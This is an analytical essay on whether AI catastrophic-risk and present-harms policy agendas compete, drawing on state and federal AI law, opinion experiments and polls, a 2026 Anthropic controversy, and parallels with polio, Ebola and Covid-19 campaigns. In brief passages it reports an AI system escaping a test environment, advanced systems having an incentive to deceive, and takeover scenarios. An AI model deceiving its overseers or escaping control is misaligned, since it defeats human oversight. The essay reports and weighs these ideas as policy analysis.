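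The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 mainly serves the catastrophic-risk agenda. It protects employees who assess or manage critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who finds illegal discrimination in a hiring product must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which already protects workers who report illegal conduct. Neither law covers present harms that are serious but legal. For example, an employee may learn that a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it, which may not be illegal. Legislators could cover this case by widening SB 53's definition of danger.

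Other rules do not serve both agendas so easily. SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is a reasonable way to identify the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe, but it misses a landlord's tenant-screening software, which needs far less computation. Conversely, a plan for users with suicidal thoughts does not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

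### Federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The ban would have covered laws on chatbots, discrimination and catastrophic risk, so both camps had a reason to oppose it. Its opponents included child-safety campaigners, 40 state attorneys general and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican members of Congress were promoting similar language again by November.

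In December 2025 President Trump, acting without Congress, signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that works largely on present harms. Its director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 to treat laws like Colorado's as partly preempted, EPIC made the same objection to the agency.

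Colorado's 2024 law was meant to prevent a present harm, discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may not have decided the outcome, because Colorado had already postponed the law once. But the pressure on the state came from a company and a federal government that objected to regulation, and there is no sign that warnings about extinction played a part.

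In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have required audits of leading AI companies twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two camps had again opposed the same proposal for different reasons.

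Groups focused on catastrophic risk and groups focused on present harms could still split because their reasons differ. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the main tools of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for minors, so companion-chatbot laws would probably survive. A catastrophic-risk group might accept these terms if the federal audits were strict, since a single national rule would bind every leading company.

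Present-harms groups would keep more of their existing laws under this bill than they would have under the 2025 ban, but they could lose the shared tools. A state might be unable to require developers to audit their models for racial bias, or to report false tips to the police, if Congress had reserved audits and incident reports for itself. Broadband Breakfast also asks whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights would hold if courts read the word "developer" broadly. A landlord who adapts a model to screen tenants might count as a developer as well as a user.

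In November 2026 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. That would remove most of the conflict, because neither camp would have to give up a strong state law to get a federal one. A judge could still find it hard to decide which law was stronger if, for example, the federal law required companies to report escapes from test environments and the state law required them to report discrimination.

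## Public attention and public trust

Legislators have more reason to pass laws on audits, incident reports or chatbots if voters care about the dangers and believe the people who describe them. The distraction claim is that warnings of extinction use up attention that present harms need. Most experiments and opinion polls are evidence against this, at least among ordinary citizens. Fewer people have studied whether such warnings reduce trust in those who issue them, but polio campaigns show how a programme can lose the trust of the families it depends on by repeatedly making the same request.

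### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

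In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

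Participants then rated statements about extinction, immediate harms and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it. For "likelihood", they rated how likely the problem was to occur within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two ratings in May, after realising that people might be combining likelihood and impact when they answered the capability question.

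The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted upwards because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
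|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
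| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. That worry does not appear to have reduced concern about immediate harms, since all but one of the other rows show rises, though most of these are too small to distinguish from chance.

The exception is close to what critics fear, which is that someone who has just read about the end of humanity may see biased hiring software as minor. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In the June experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is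 unlikely, though a small one is possible.

The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated only one statement of each kind, while people in June rated them all. Either difference might explain the gap. If both results deserve equal weight, the average effect is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to support the distraction claim.

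In June, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They scored the two about the same for impact, which is surprising given that one of them is human extinction. Perhaps people already rate mass unemployment so high that a ten-point scale leaves little room above it.

An earlier and much smaller survey had a similar result. In a 2023 project for an AI governance course, Daniel Friedrich prompted students to think about AI safety and found that they then gave more support to work on AI ethics. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI ethics.

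### What one sitting leaves open

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight away. Critics of the extinction debate are talking about years of coverage, which could have an effect that one sitting does not.

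The comparison with a control group also doesn't measure whether coverage of one danger displaces coverage of another. A newspaper editor may drop a story on wrongful arrests to make room for one on extinction, and the newspaper's readers then lose a story that the control group never had. Rating scales miss this competition too, because a participant can give both dangers a nine, while a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them.

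The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the people who choose which bills to draft. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

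### After the warnings of 2023

The pause letter and the one-sentence statement both came out in 2023, so that year allows a rough check of whether warnings of extinction crowd out attention to present harms among officials and campaigners as well as readers. If they do, the effect should have appeared in the second half of the year, when the warnings were new and prominent.

At the end of October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by AI, had argued that month that putting hypothetical dangers first shifts money and legislators' attention away from existing harms. She called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on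 deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and deception in elections.

The campaigners also kept the public's attention. Google searches for Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini and several organisations that work on present harms mostly held steady or rose during and after that spring's coverage of extinction. Critics such as Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. The clearest sign of a loss was that searches for copyright were slightly lower when interest in extinction was high, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

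Some of the campaigners' grants also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year.

The British government's summit in November 2023 is the best evidence on the other side. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. That is a reasonable division of work for a two-day meeting, provided somebody funds and attends the other processes.

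Together, these signs make a large, immediate displacement in 2023 unlikely. They cannot show what would have happened without the warnings, because public interest in AI was growing fast enough to hide a loss. They also cover only a few months, and foundations and legislatures often take longer to change course.

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). The share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% were worried about the growing use of AI, up from 68% in 2023.

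People also remain much more likely to worry about present harms than about extinction. In a YouGov survey of March 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. In an Anthropic survey, losing jobs to AI was the most common fear among both Democrats and Republicans and in every state.

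### The messages that move people

If people already worry more about jobs than extinction, campaigners may do better to talk about jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

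This method made people choose between messages, which the headline experiments did not. Each person saw each message about three times, so their choices produced a ranking. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, which worked consistently whatever the wording. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most population groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

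Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for this result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these explanations hold for AI.

Their Google data give some support to the last one. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, then stayed very low, even during the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

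The test is a limited guide for campaigners because it ranks messages against each other, so the winner may still persuade few people. It also records what people say would move them, not what they do. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. With only three messages on each theme, one badly written sentence can also lower a theme's score, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

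The results are also less encouraging for the present-harms agenda than they first appear. Inequality, the theme closest to discrimination and labour abuses, was among the weaker ones. Similarly, the large majorities in the polls worry about jobs, misinformation and privacy. A tenant rejected by biased software cannot count on that concern for help, just as a patient with a neglected disease cannot count on public enthusiasm for vaccines.

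Trippenbach and colleagues, who describe themselves as part of the AI safety community, want to use concrete harms to help prevent catastrophic ones. They expect outrage about chatbots and suicide to create demand for laws that would also restrain more dangerous systems. The measures they list include safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Their model is environmental campaigning, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

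Some warn that public pressure may produce only shallow rules, such as age limits on chatbots. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots is a mixed case. It requires break reminders, which do nothing about dangerous models, but it also gives people a right to sue, which is a form of liability.

### September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, more than 100 million people or accounts viewed the post within days. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million.

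This surge is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot engage with extinction, but views are a weak measure of engagement, because one person can account for several and many people scroll past without reading. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act, and a post's view count does not show that.

Lichtenberg links the post's reach to anger about data centres, which people already experience. Public opinion on data centres had been evenly split but turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in one poll opposed building them quickly and 77% worried about electricity prices. No such anger existed when Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. If this explanation is right, a present grievance helped the catastrophic-risk agenda win attention, whereas critics usually discuss spillover in the opposite direction.

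There is a less flattering explanation than timing. Lichtenberg also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible to each new person because so many others are already repeating it. False warnings can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience was not evidence that he was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

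Politicians reacted faster than they had to earlier warnings. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that senators were still on their summer break and lawmakers were focused on other matters, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. According to *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the heads of the AI companies then asked for a slowdown, which kept the subject in the news.

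The months after September are the best opportunity so far to test the distraction claim on legislators. If attention is fixed, hearings and news stories on discrimination, labour and chatbots should have become rarer, or grown more slowly than before. No one seems to have published a count of these yet, and the polls above were all taken too early to help. Some reporters covered catastrophic risk and present harms together. Common Dreams, for example, followed its account of the extinction warnings with the views of researchers who feared grave effects on society even if humanity survives. But this is a single example from an outlet that already cared about both.

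### Refusing the polio vaccine

Attention is easier to win than trust. In 2012 Closser and her colleagues found frequent and vehement refusals of the polio vaccine in two of the eight districts where they studied polio campaigns: Kumbotso, in the Nigerian state of Kano, and SITE Town, in Karachi. Vaccinators made eight rounds of home visits a year in Kano and ten in Karachi. Yet in the Nigerian region that includes Kano, only 9% of children had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which clinics were supposed to provide.

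Families noticed the contrast. A health worker in Kano told the researchers that people "need malaria tablets more than polio vaccine". The same worker said people complained that the government had done nothing for the poor when fuel prices rose, but sent community leaders to persuade them when they refused the polio drops. In Karachi, a mother who had refused the polio vaccine said she approved of routine vaccination but could not trust the polio workers. She wanted free medicine and "a doctor sitting in the clinic".

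These parents could accept that vaccines work and still refuse them. The frequent visits showed them that the government could reach their door when it wanted to, which made the empty clinic look like the government's choice. Refusing was also one of the few ways to make officials listen, since a campaign to eradicate a disease needs to vaccinate almost every child. A United Nations employee in Karachi thought that some people resisted because the government was ignoring their other needs.

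Small gifts did not repair the damage. Since 2006, Nigeria's policy had been for teams to bring vitamin A, soap and milk to the door, and to offer other vaccines, deworming tablets and bed nets at fixed posts. In the district Closser studied, teams mostly brought toys and sweets, which people saw as a bribe to accept the drops. Some health workers thought the bribe worked, while others said people took the vaccine unwillingly.

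In Purba Champaran, in the Indian state of Bihar, people told the researchers they used to fear vaccination but now largely accepted it. Closser thinks much better health services were probably the main reason, along with the 2009 plan that widened polio workers' duties. This fits the complaints in Kano and Karachi, where some families refused vaccination because their other needs went unmet.

This evidence comes from interviews and observation, so it cannot show how many families refused for this reason and how many because they feared the vaccine. But people in two districts on different continents made very similar complaints, which surprised Closser, an anthropologist who had expected local explanations.

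### Discounting the messenger

People who work on AI have made similar complaints. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a critique written from the viewpoint of poorer countries, questions whether extinction should rank as the most important risk. It accuses rich countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and gives the example of Kenya, which suffered misinformation wars even before chatbots existed. A Kenyan who hears a British minister warn about superintelligence may well wonder why the minister did nothing about the misinformation.

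Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has made the same criticism of Anthropic. She says that from its first safety policy onwards, the company concentrated on possible catastrophes at the expense of harm from current systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. When Anthropic weakened that policy in 2026, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety". By then, people had used its chatbot in fraud schemes and to steal data from the Mexican government.

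These are the views of critics, and nobody seems to have measured whether the public shares them. Hoes and Gilardi varied the message and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme, but neither study varied the speaker. A useful experiment would give all participants the same warning of extinction but attribute it to different people, such as a campaigner against biased software, someone who calls bias a trivial problem, and the head of an AI company. If the warning worked equally well from all three, the parallel with Kano would be weak.

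Polls offer some indirect evidence. In a survey of 3,008 American voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters both thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two issues. They resemble the Karachi mother, who did not dispute that polio was dangerous but wanted something else first. Other explanations also fit. For example, people may agree with an alarming statement in a survey without really believing it.

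Doubts about AI companies are better documented. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor. In a five-country survey cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Both surveys asked about companies' conduct. People who distrust a company can still believe its warnings, as they would believe a tobacco company that admitted cigarettes were harmful.

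AI companies are a harder case because a warning about their product's power may also advertise it. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that it does. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* the related charge that companies want to raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour them. The three reporters think it would be reckless to dismiss the warnings, because the dozens of people they had talked to inside the companies sounded increasingly frightened. That fear is consistent with both views, since a researcher can sincerely believe a warning that also helps the company's marketing.

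Coxon seems to have expected the suspicion. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That should make him more believable than an executive, but it does not explain the size of his audience, because Leike and Hinton had also given up jobs at leading companies. Hubinger, who still worked for Anthropic, helped the warning spread by endorsing it, so people did not simply ignore those building the systems.

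Investors heard the warnings too. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the documents they published before selling shares to the public. On 19 November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Buyers may have thought the danger was unlikely, or that other people would bear most of it. Either way, talk of extinction did not deter them, which makes it harder for the companies to argue that they warn the public against their own interest.

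### The statement against Anthropic

The day before the sale, *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of "racing" to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

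The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly describes the signatories as a "rare coalition". Many, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaign against the risk of human extinction from AI. Others are better known for work on harms that AI already causes. Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems, and Ed Newton-Rex campaigns for artists whose work companies use to train models. The philosopher Émile Torres is a prominent critic of the movement that made extinction a priority. Price, who wanted a single community for both agendas, also signed.

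Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also noticed that Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, had signed. Verdon wants faster AI development and presumably signed because he dislikes Anthropic's lobbying for regulation, while Soares wants much stricter regulation. The accusation about self-serving rules is vague enough for both of them to support.

The statement suggests that people in both camps can separate a warning from the company that gives it. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI escaping control, but not whether it will happen, so someone who thinks the danger absurd can sign alongside someone who expects it within three years. They share a complaint that the company has gained money and influence from its reputation for caution. The text mentions no present harm such as discrimination or lost jobs.

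For the catastrophic-risk side, signing the 2026 statement meant making a concession that the one-sentence statement of 2023 had not required. The Center for AI Safety organised both. Company heads had signed the 2023 statement, and some AI ethics researchers would cooperate only if the other side admitted that talk of extinction served the industry. The 2026 signatories, some of whom had campaigned about extinction for years, come close to admitting this about one company.

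That may make it easier for people like Chowdhury and Soares to work together. The signatures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, because the more than 1,000 people who signed chose to, so they aren't a representative sample. Stix and Maas would also find the agreement too loose, because they advise tying such agreements to a specific measure, and the signatories ask the public only to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power. If Congress took up a bill to slow AI development, Verdon and Soares would be on opposite sides again.

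## Where the comparison fails

The people who signed the statement against Anthropic had a common opponent, whereas supporters of polio campaigns and supporters of clinics never did, because nobody makes money from the polio virus. This is one of several differences that make the AI agendas more or less likely to compete than the health programmes were.

### No vaccine

The smallpox campaign started with a working vaccine, so its managers knew what to buy and whom to hire. Nobody has a proven remedy for catastrophic AI risk, so work on it takes fewer people away from other duties. Polio campaigns borrowed health workers from clinics, but alignment researchers have no reason to borrow a labour inspectorate's staff. Work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms are therefore less likely than a polio campaign and a clinic to compete for ordinary workers, though they may still compete for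 the few people who can examine the inside of a model.

Competition for money is more likely in AI than in health. Smallpox planners could ask for a definite sum because they knew the price of a dose. Catastrophic AI risk has no known remedy, so nobody can say how much research is enough, and advocates can always make a case for more.

The lack of a remedy can also make specialists depend on general services. During the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in December 2013, doctors had no treatment or vaccine (Fall, 2019, *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia*). Health workers had to find the sick, isolate them, and check everyone they had met for 21 days, which is ordinary public health work. The nearest equivalent for AI is to not build a dangerous system, or to keep it switched off. That would require inspectors who can enter a data centre and courts that can enforce an order. If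 researchers find no technical solution, the catastrophic-risk agenda will need the same kind of institutions as the present-harms agenda.

### No certificate

Eradication lets governments stop paying, but they first have to be sure the disease has gone, which is difficult even when there is a laboratory test for it. Nigeria's recorded cases of wild polio fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015, but in 2016 the country discovered that the virus had been spreading undetected. According to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*, certification came only in 2020, and officials then had to decide what to do with the polio programme's emergency centres.

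Nobody could issue such a certificate for AI. Thorstad, who doubts the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover, accepts that people may struggle to detect the wrong goals in an advanced system, because such systems are hard to interpret and may have an incentive to deceive. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pessimists whose interviews Koçak and colleagues analysed, thinks nobody can ever guarantee permanent safety. He says it would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

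That is a much stricter standard than health officials use. Two laboratories still hold smallpox virus, and nobody says the campaign failed. Governments might likewise accept reasonable evidence that AI systems are under control, but they would have to collect it again for each new generation of models. Work on catastrophic risk will therefore keep needing money, which makes decades of competition for it more likely.

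However, a permanent programme is easier to share. Officials in several countries hesitated to rely on polio surveillance for other diseases because they expected it to end. An equality regulator that wanted to use a government institute's access to AI models would have less reason to worry that the access would end.

### Preparing for an event that may not come

Laboratories can count malaria cases, but no AI takeover has happened, so people argue mostly about forecasts and causes. Of the basic disagreements about extinction that Koçak and colleagues found, only 19% concerned present facts. Disease campaigns are therefore a poor parallel in this respect. A closer one is the more recent dispute between global health security (preparing for epidemics that cross borders) and universal health coverage (good care for everyone without financial hardship).

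For *Towards a coherent global health architecture*, Lal (2025) interviewed 31 senior officials from governments, donors, international agencies and civil society about these two agendas. Many thought each depended on the other. They also described competition for resources and said some colleagues were keen to deliver only their own agenda. A donor said people's jobs and incentives often did not fit with integration, even where it had high-level support. A former official from a richer country said universal coverage had been "forgotten" and "deprioritized" during Covid-19.

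Polio vaccination rounds take nurses from their clinics several times a year. Epidemic preparedness takes very little from primary care in quiet years, when there are no victims to attract money, but a great deal once an epidemic starts. If AI follows the pattern of preparedness, work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms will be unlikely to compete in ordinary times, when voters worry more about jobs and privacy, and much more likely to compete after a serious scare.

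### Ebola in Liberia and Nigeria

Ebola infected 28,616 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and killed 11,310. Before the epidemic Liberia had 50 doctors for 4.3 million people. About a year into the epidemic, *Health-system resilience*, by Kieny, Evans and colleagues at WHO (2014), attributed the poor response to shortages of health workers and to weak surveillance, drug supply and management in the three countries.

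In 2004, a year after its civil war ended, Liberia adopted a system for detecting and reporting many diseases at once. Nyenswah, Skrip and colleagues (2023), in *Documenting the development, adoption and pre-ebola implementation of Liberia’s integrated disease surveillance*, reviewed 112 documents and interviewed 29 people to find out why it was still not working properly ten years later. Each of the 15 counties had only one person assigned to the system. Polio money paid for the motorcycles, laboratories could do little testing, and what health promotion there was focused on polio. When Ebola arrived, rumours spread, and some families hid sick relatives or buried the dead in secret.

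Nyenswah and colleagues blame both a lack of money and an abundance of vertical programmes. Nyenswah had held a key position in Liberia's health sector, and took steps to limit how this affected the interviews. The account supports both sides of the old dispute. Vertical programmes held back the general system, but that system had little money or staff of its own, and one of those programmes supplied its transport.

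Nigeria's experience is better evidence for narrow programmes. On 20 July 2014 a sick man flew from Liberia to Lagos, and doctors diagnosed Ebola three days later. The government made the deputy manager of its polio emergency centre head of the Ebola response. Polio officers who were used to searching for paralysed children now traced people who had been in contact with Ebola patients, using the mobile phone reporting that the polio programme had developed to track its vaccinators. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) reports that the teams followed 892 contacts and lost track of only one. Nigeria had 20 confirmed or probable cases and eight deaths, and was free of Ebola after 93 days.

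Most of these researchers worked for WHO, which supported the polio programme, so they had reason to praise it. Nigeria was also lucky that Ebola arrived with one traveller whose illness doctors recognised quickly, whereas Liberia had to deal with people crossing its land borders. Even so, the polio programme's experienced staff could start work at once. Its emergency centre had opened less than two years earlier, in October 2012, so a narrow programme can build useful emergency capacity quickly.

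The epidemic also killed people who never caught Ebola, because clinics closed and patients stayed away for fear of infection. *Effects of Response to 2014–2015 Ebola Outbreak on Deaths from Malaria, HIV/AIDS* (Parpia, Ndeffo-Mbah and colleagues, 2016) uses computer modelling to estimate that halving treatment for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis would cause about 10,600 extra deaths in the three countries, compared with just under 10,000 reported deaths from Ebola by early March 2015. About 6,800 of the extra deaths would be young children with malaria. The halving is an assumption based on reports from the time, and the margins are wide. The estimate for Guinea, for example, runs from about 2,600 to 12,400 deaths. Still, an emergency plausibly does much of its damage by interrupting ordinary care.

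An AI disaster could do similar damage. After a cyberattack that shut down hospitals and power grids, the officials who normally handle discrimination or fraud might spend months on the emergency. People who work on present harms therefore have their own reason to want governments to prepare for such a disaster.

### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

The Ebola evidence comes from a few countries, but Covid-19 reached almost every country. Shortly before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index scored countries' preparedness from 0 to 100, based on 37 indicators. *Global health security and universal health coverage* (Assefa, Hill and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.66 between these scores and scores for universal coverage, so few countries are strong in one and weak in the other.

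Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major European Union countries and the United Kingdom and found that those with higher preparedness scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic. By July 2021 the relationship had reversed. The early pattern arose partly because better-prepared countries counted their deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* examines the first 300 days after each country's first case. A 10% higher score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths, a difference that could be due to chance. After correction for missing deaths and the age of the population, it was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, a result of borderline statistical significance.

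*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) made similar corrections for 177 countries up to September 2021. It found that neither preparedness nor the strength of general health care was meaningfully related to how many people caught the virus or what share of them died. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, in 59 mostly richer countries. Better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. The preparedness scores may largely have been measuring wealth and stable institutions.

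*The synergistic impact of Universal Health Coverage and Global Health Security* (Kim, Headley and Tozan, 2024) compares the two agendas most directly. It tracks 12 childhood vaccinations in 192 countries, divided into four groups by their scores on the two agendas. The last column gives each group's estimated lead, in percentage points, over countries weak in both, after adjustment for income and region.

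| Countries strong in | Number | Children vaccinated, 2015–19 | Children vaccinated, 2020–21 | Estimated protection (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 17 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 1.9 (1.0 to 2.9) |
| Coverage only | 23 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.8) |
| Preparedness only | 3 | 95.7% | 94.0% | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Neither | 149 | 85.5% | 81.7% | – |

Kim and colleagues conclude that strong preparedness was probably enough to protect vaccination, while strong health coverage without it was not. That conclusion rests on Latvia, Malaysia and Thailand, the three countries strong in preparedness only. Before adjustment, vaccination fell more in these three than in the 23 countries strong in coverage only, by 1.7 points against 0.8. They did better only after the adjustment. Their average coverage score was 69, just below the cut-off of 75, while countries strong in neither averaged 54.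 The researchers had also tried several cut-offs and chosen the lowest ones that gave a significant result. The safer finding is that countries strong in both did well, which doesn't show which of the two donors should fund first.

Higher trust did go with fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that infections would have been 40% lower if people everywhere had trusted one another as much as Danes do, and 13% lower if they had trusted their governments as much as Danes do. These figures assume that trust was the cause, but trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and inequality. Still, the result fits what happened to polio workers in Kano and Karachi, whom some families turned away because officials had ignored the families' other needs. A government that asks for sudden sacrifices over an AI danger would probably also do better if it had already dealt with people's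 ordinary complaints about AI.

The parallel with pandemics works only for disasters that leave people able to respond. Clinics and contact tracers matter because most people survive an epidemic. Yann LeCun thinks good AI systems could contain the damage from bad ones, while Yampolskiy says an existential disaster allows no second chance. If Yampolskiy is right, general capacity will help against an AI takeover only by preventing it.

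### Companies that cause both kinds of harm

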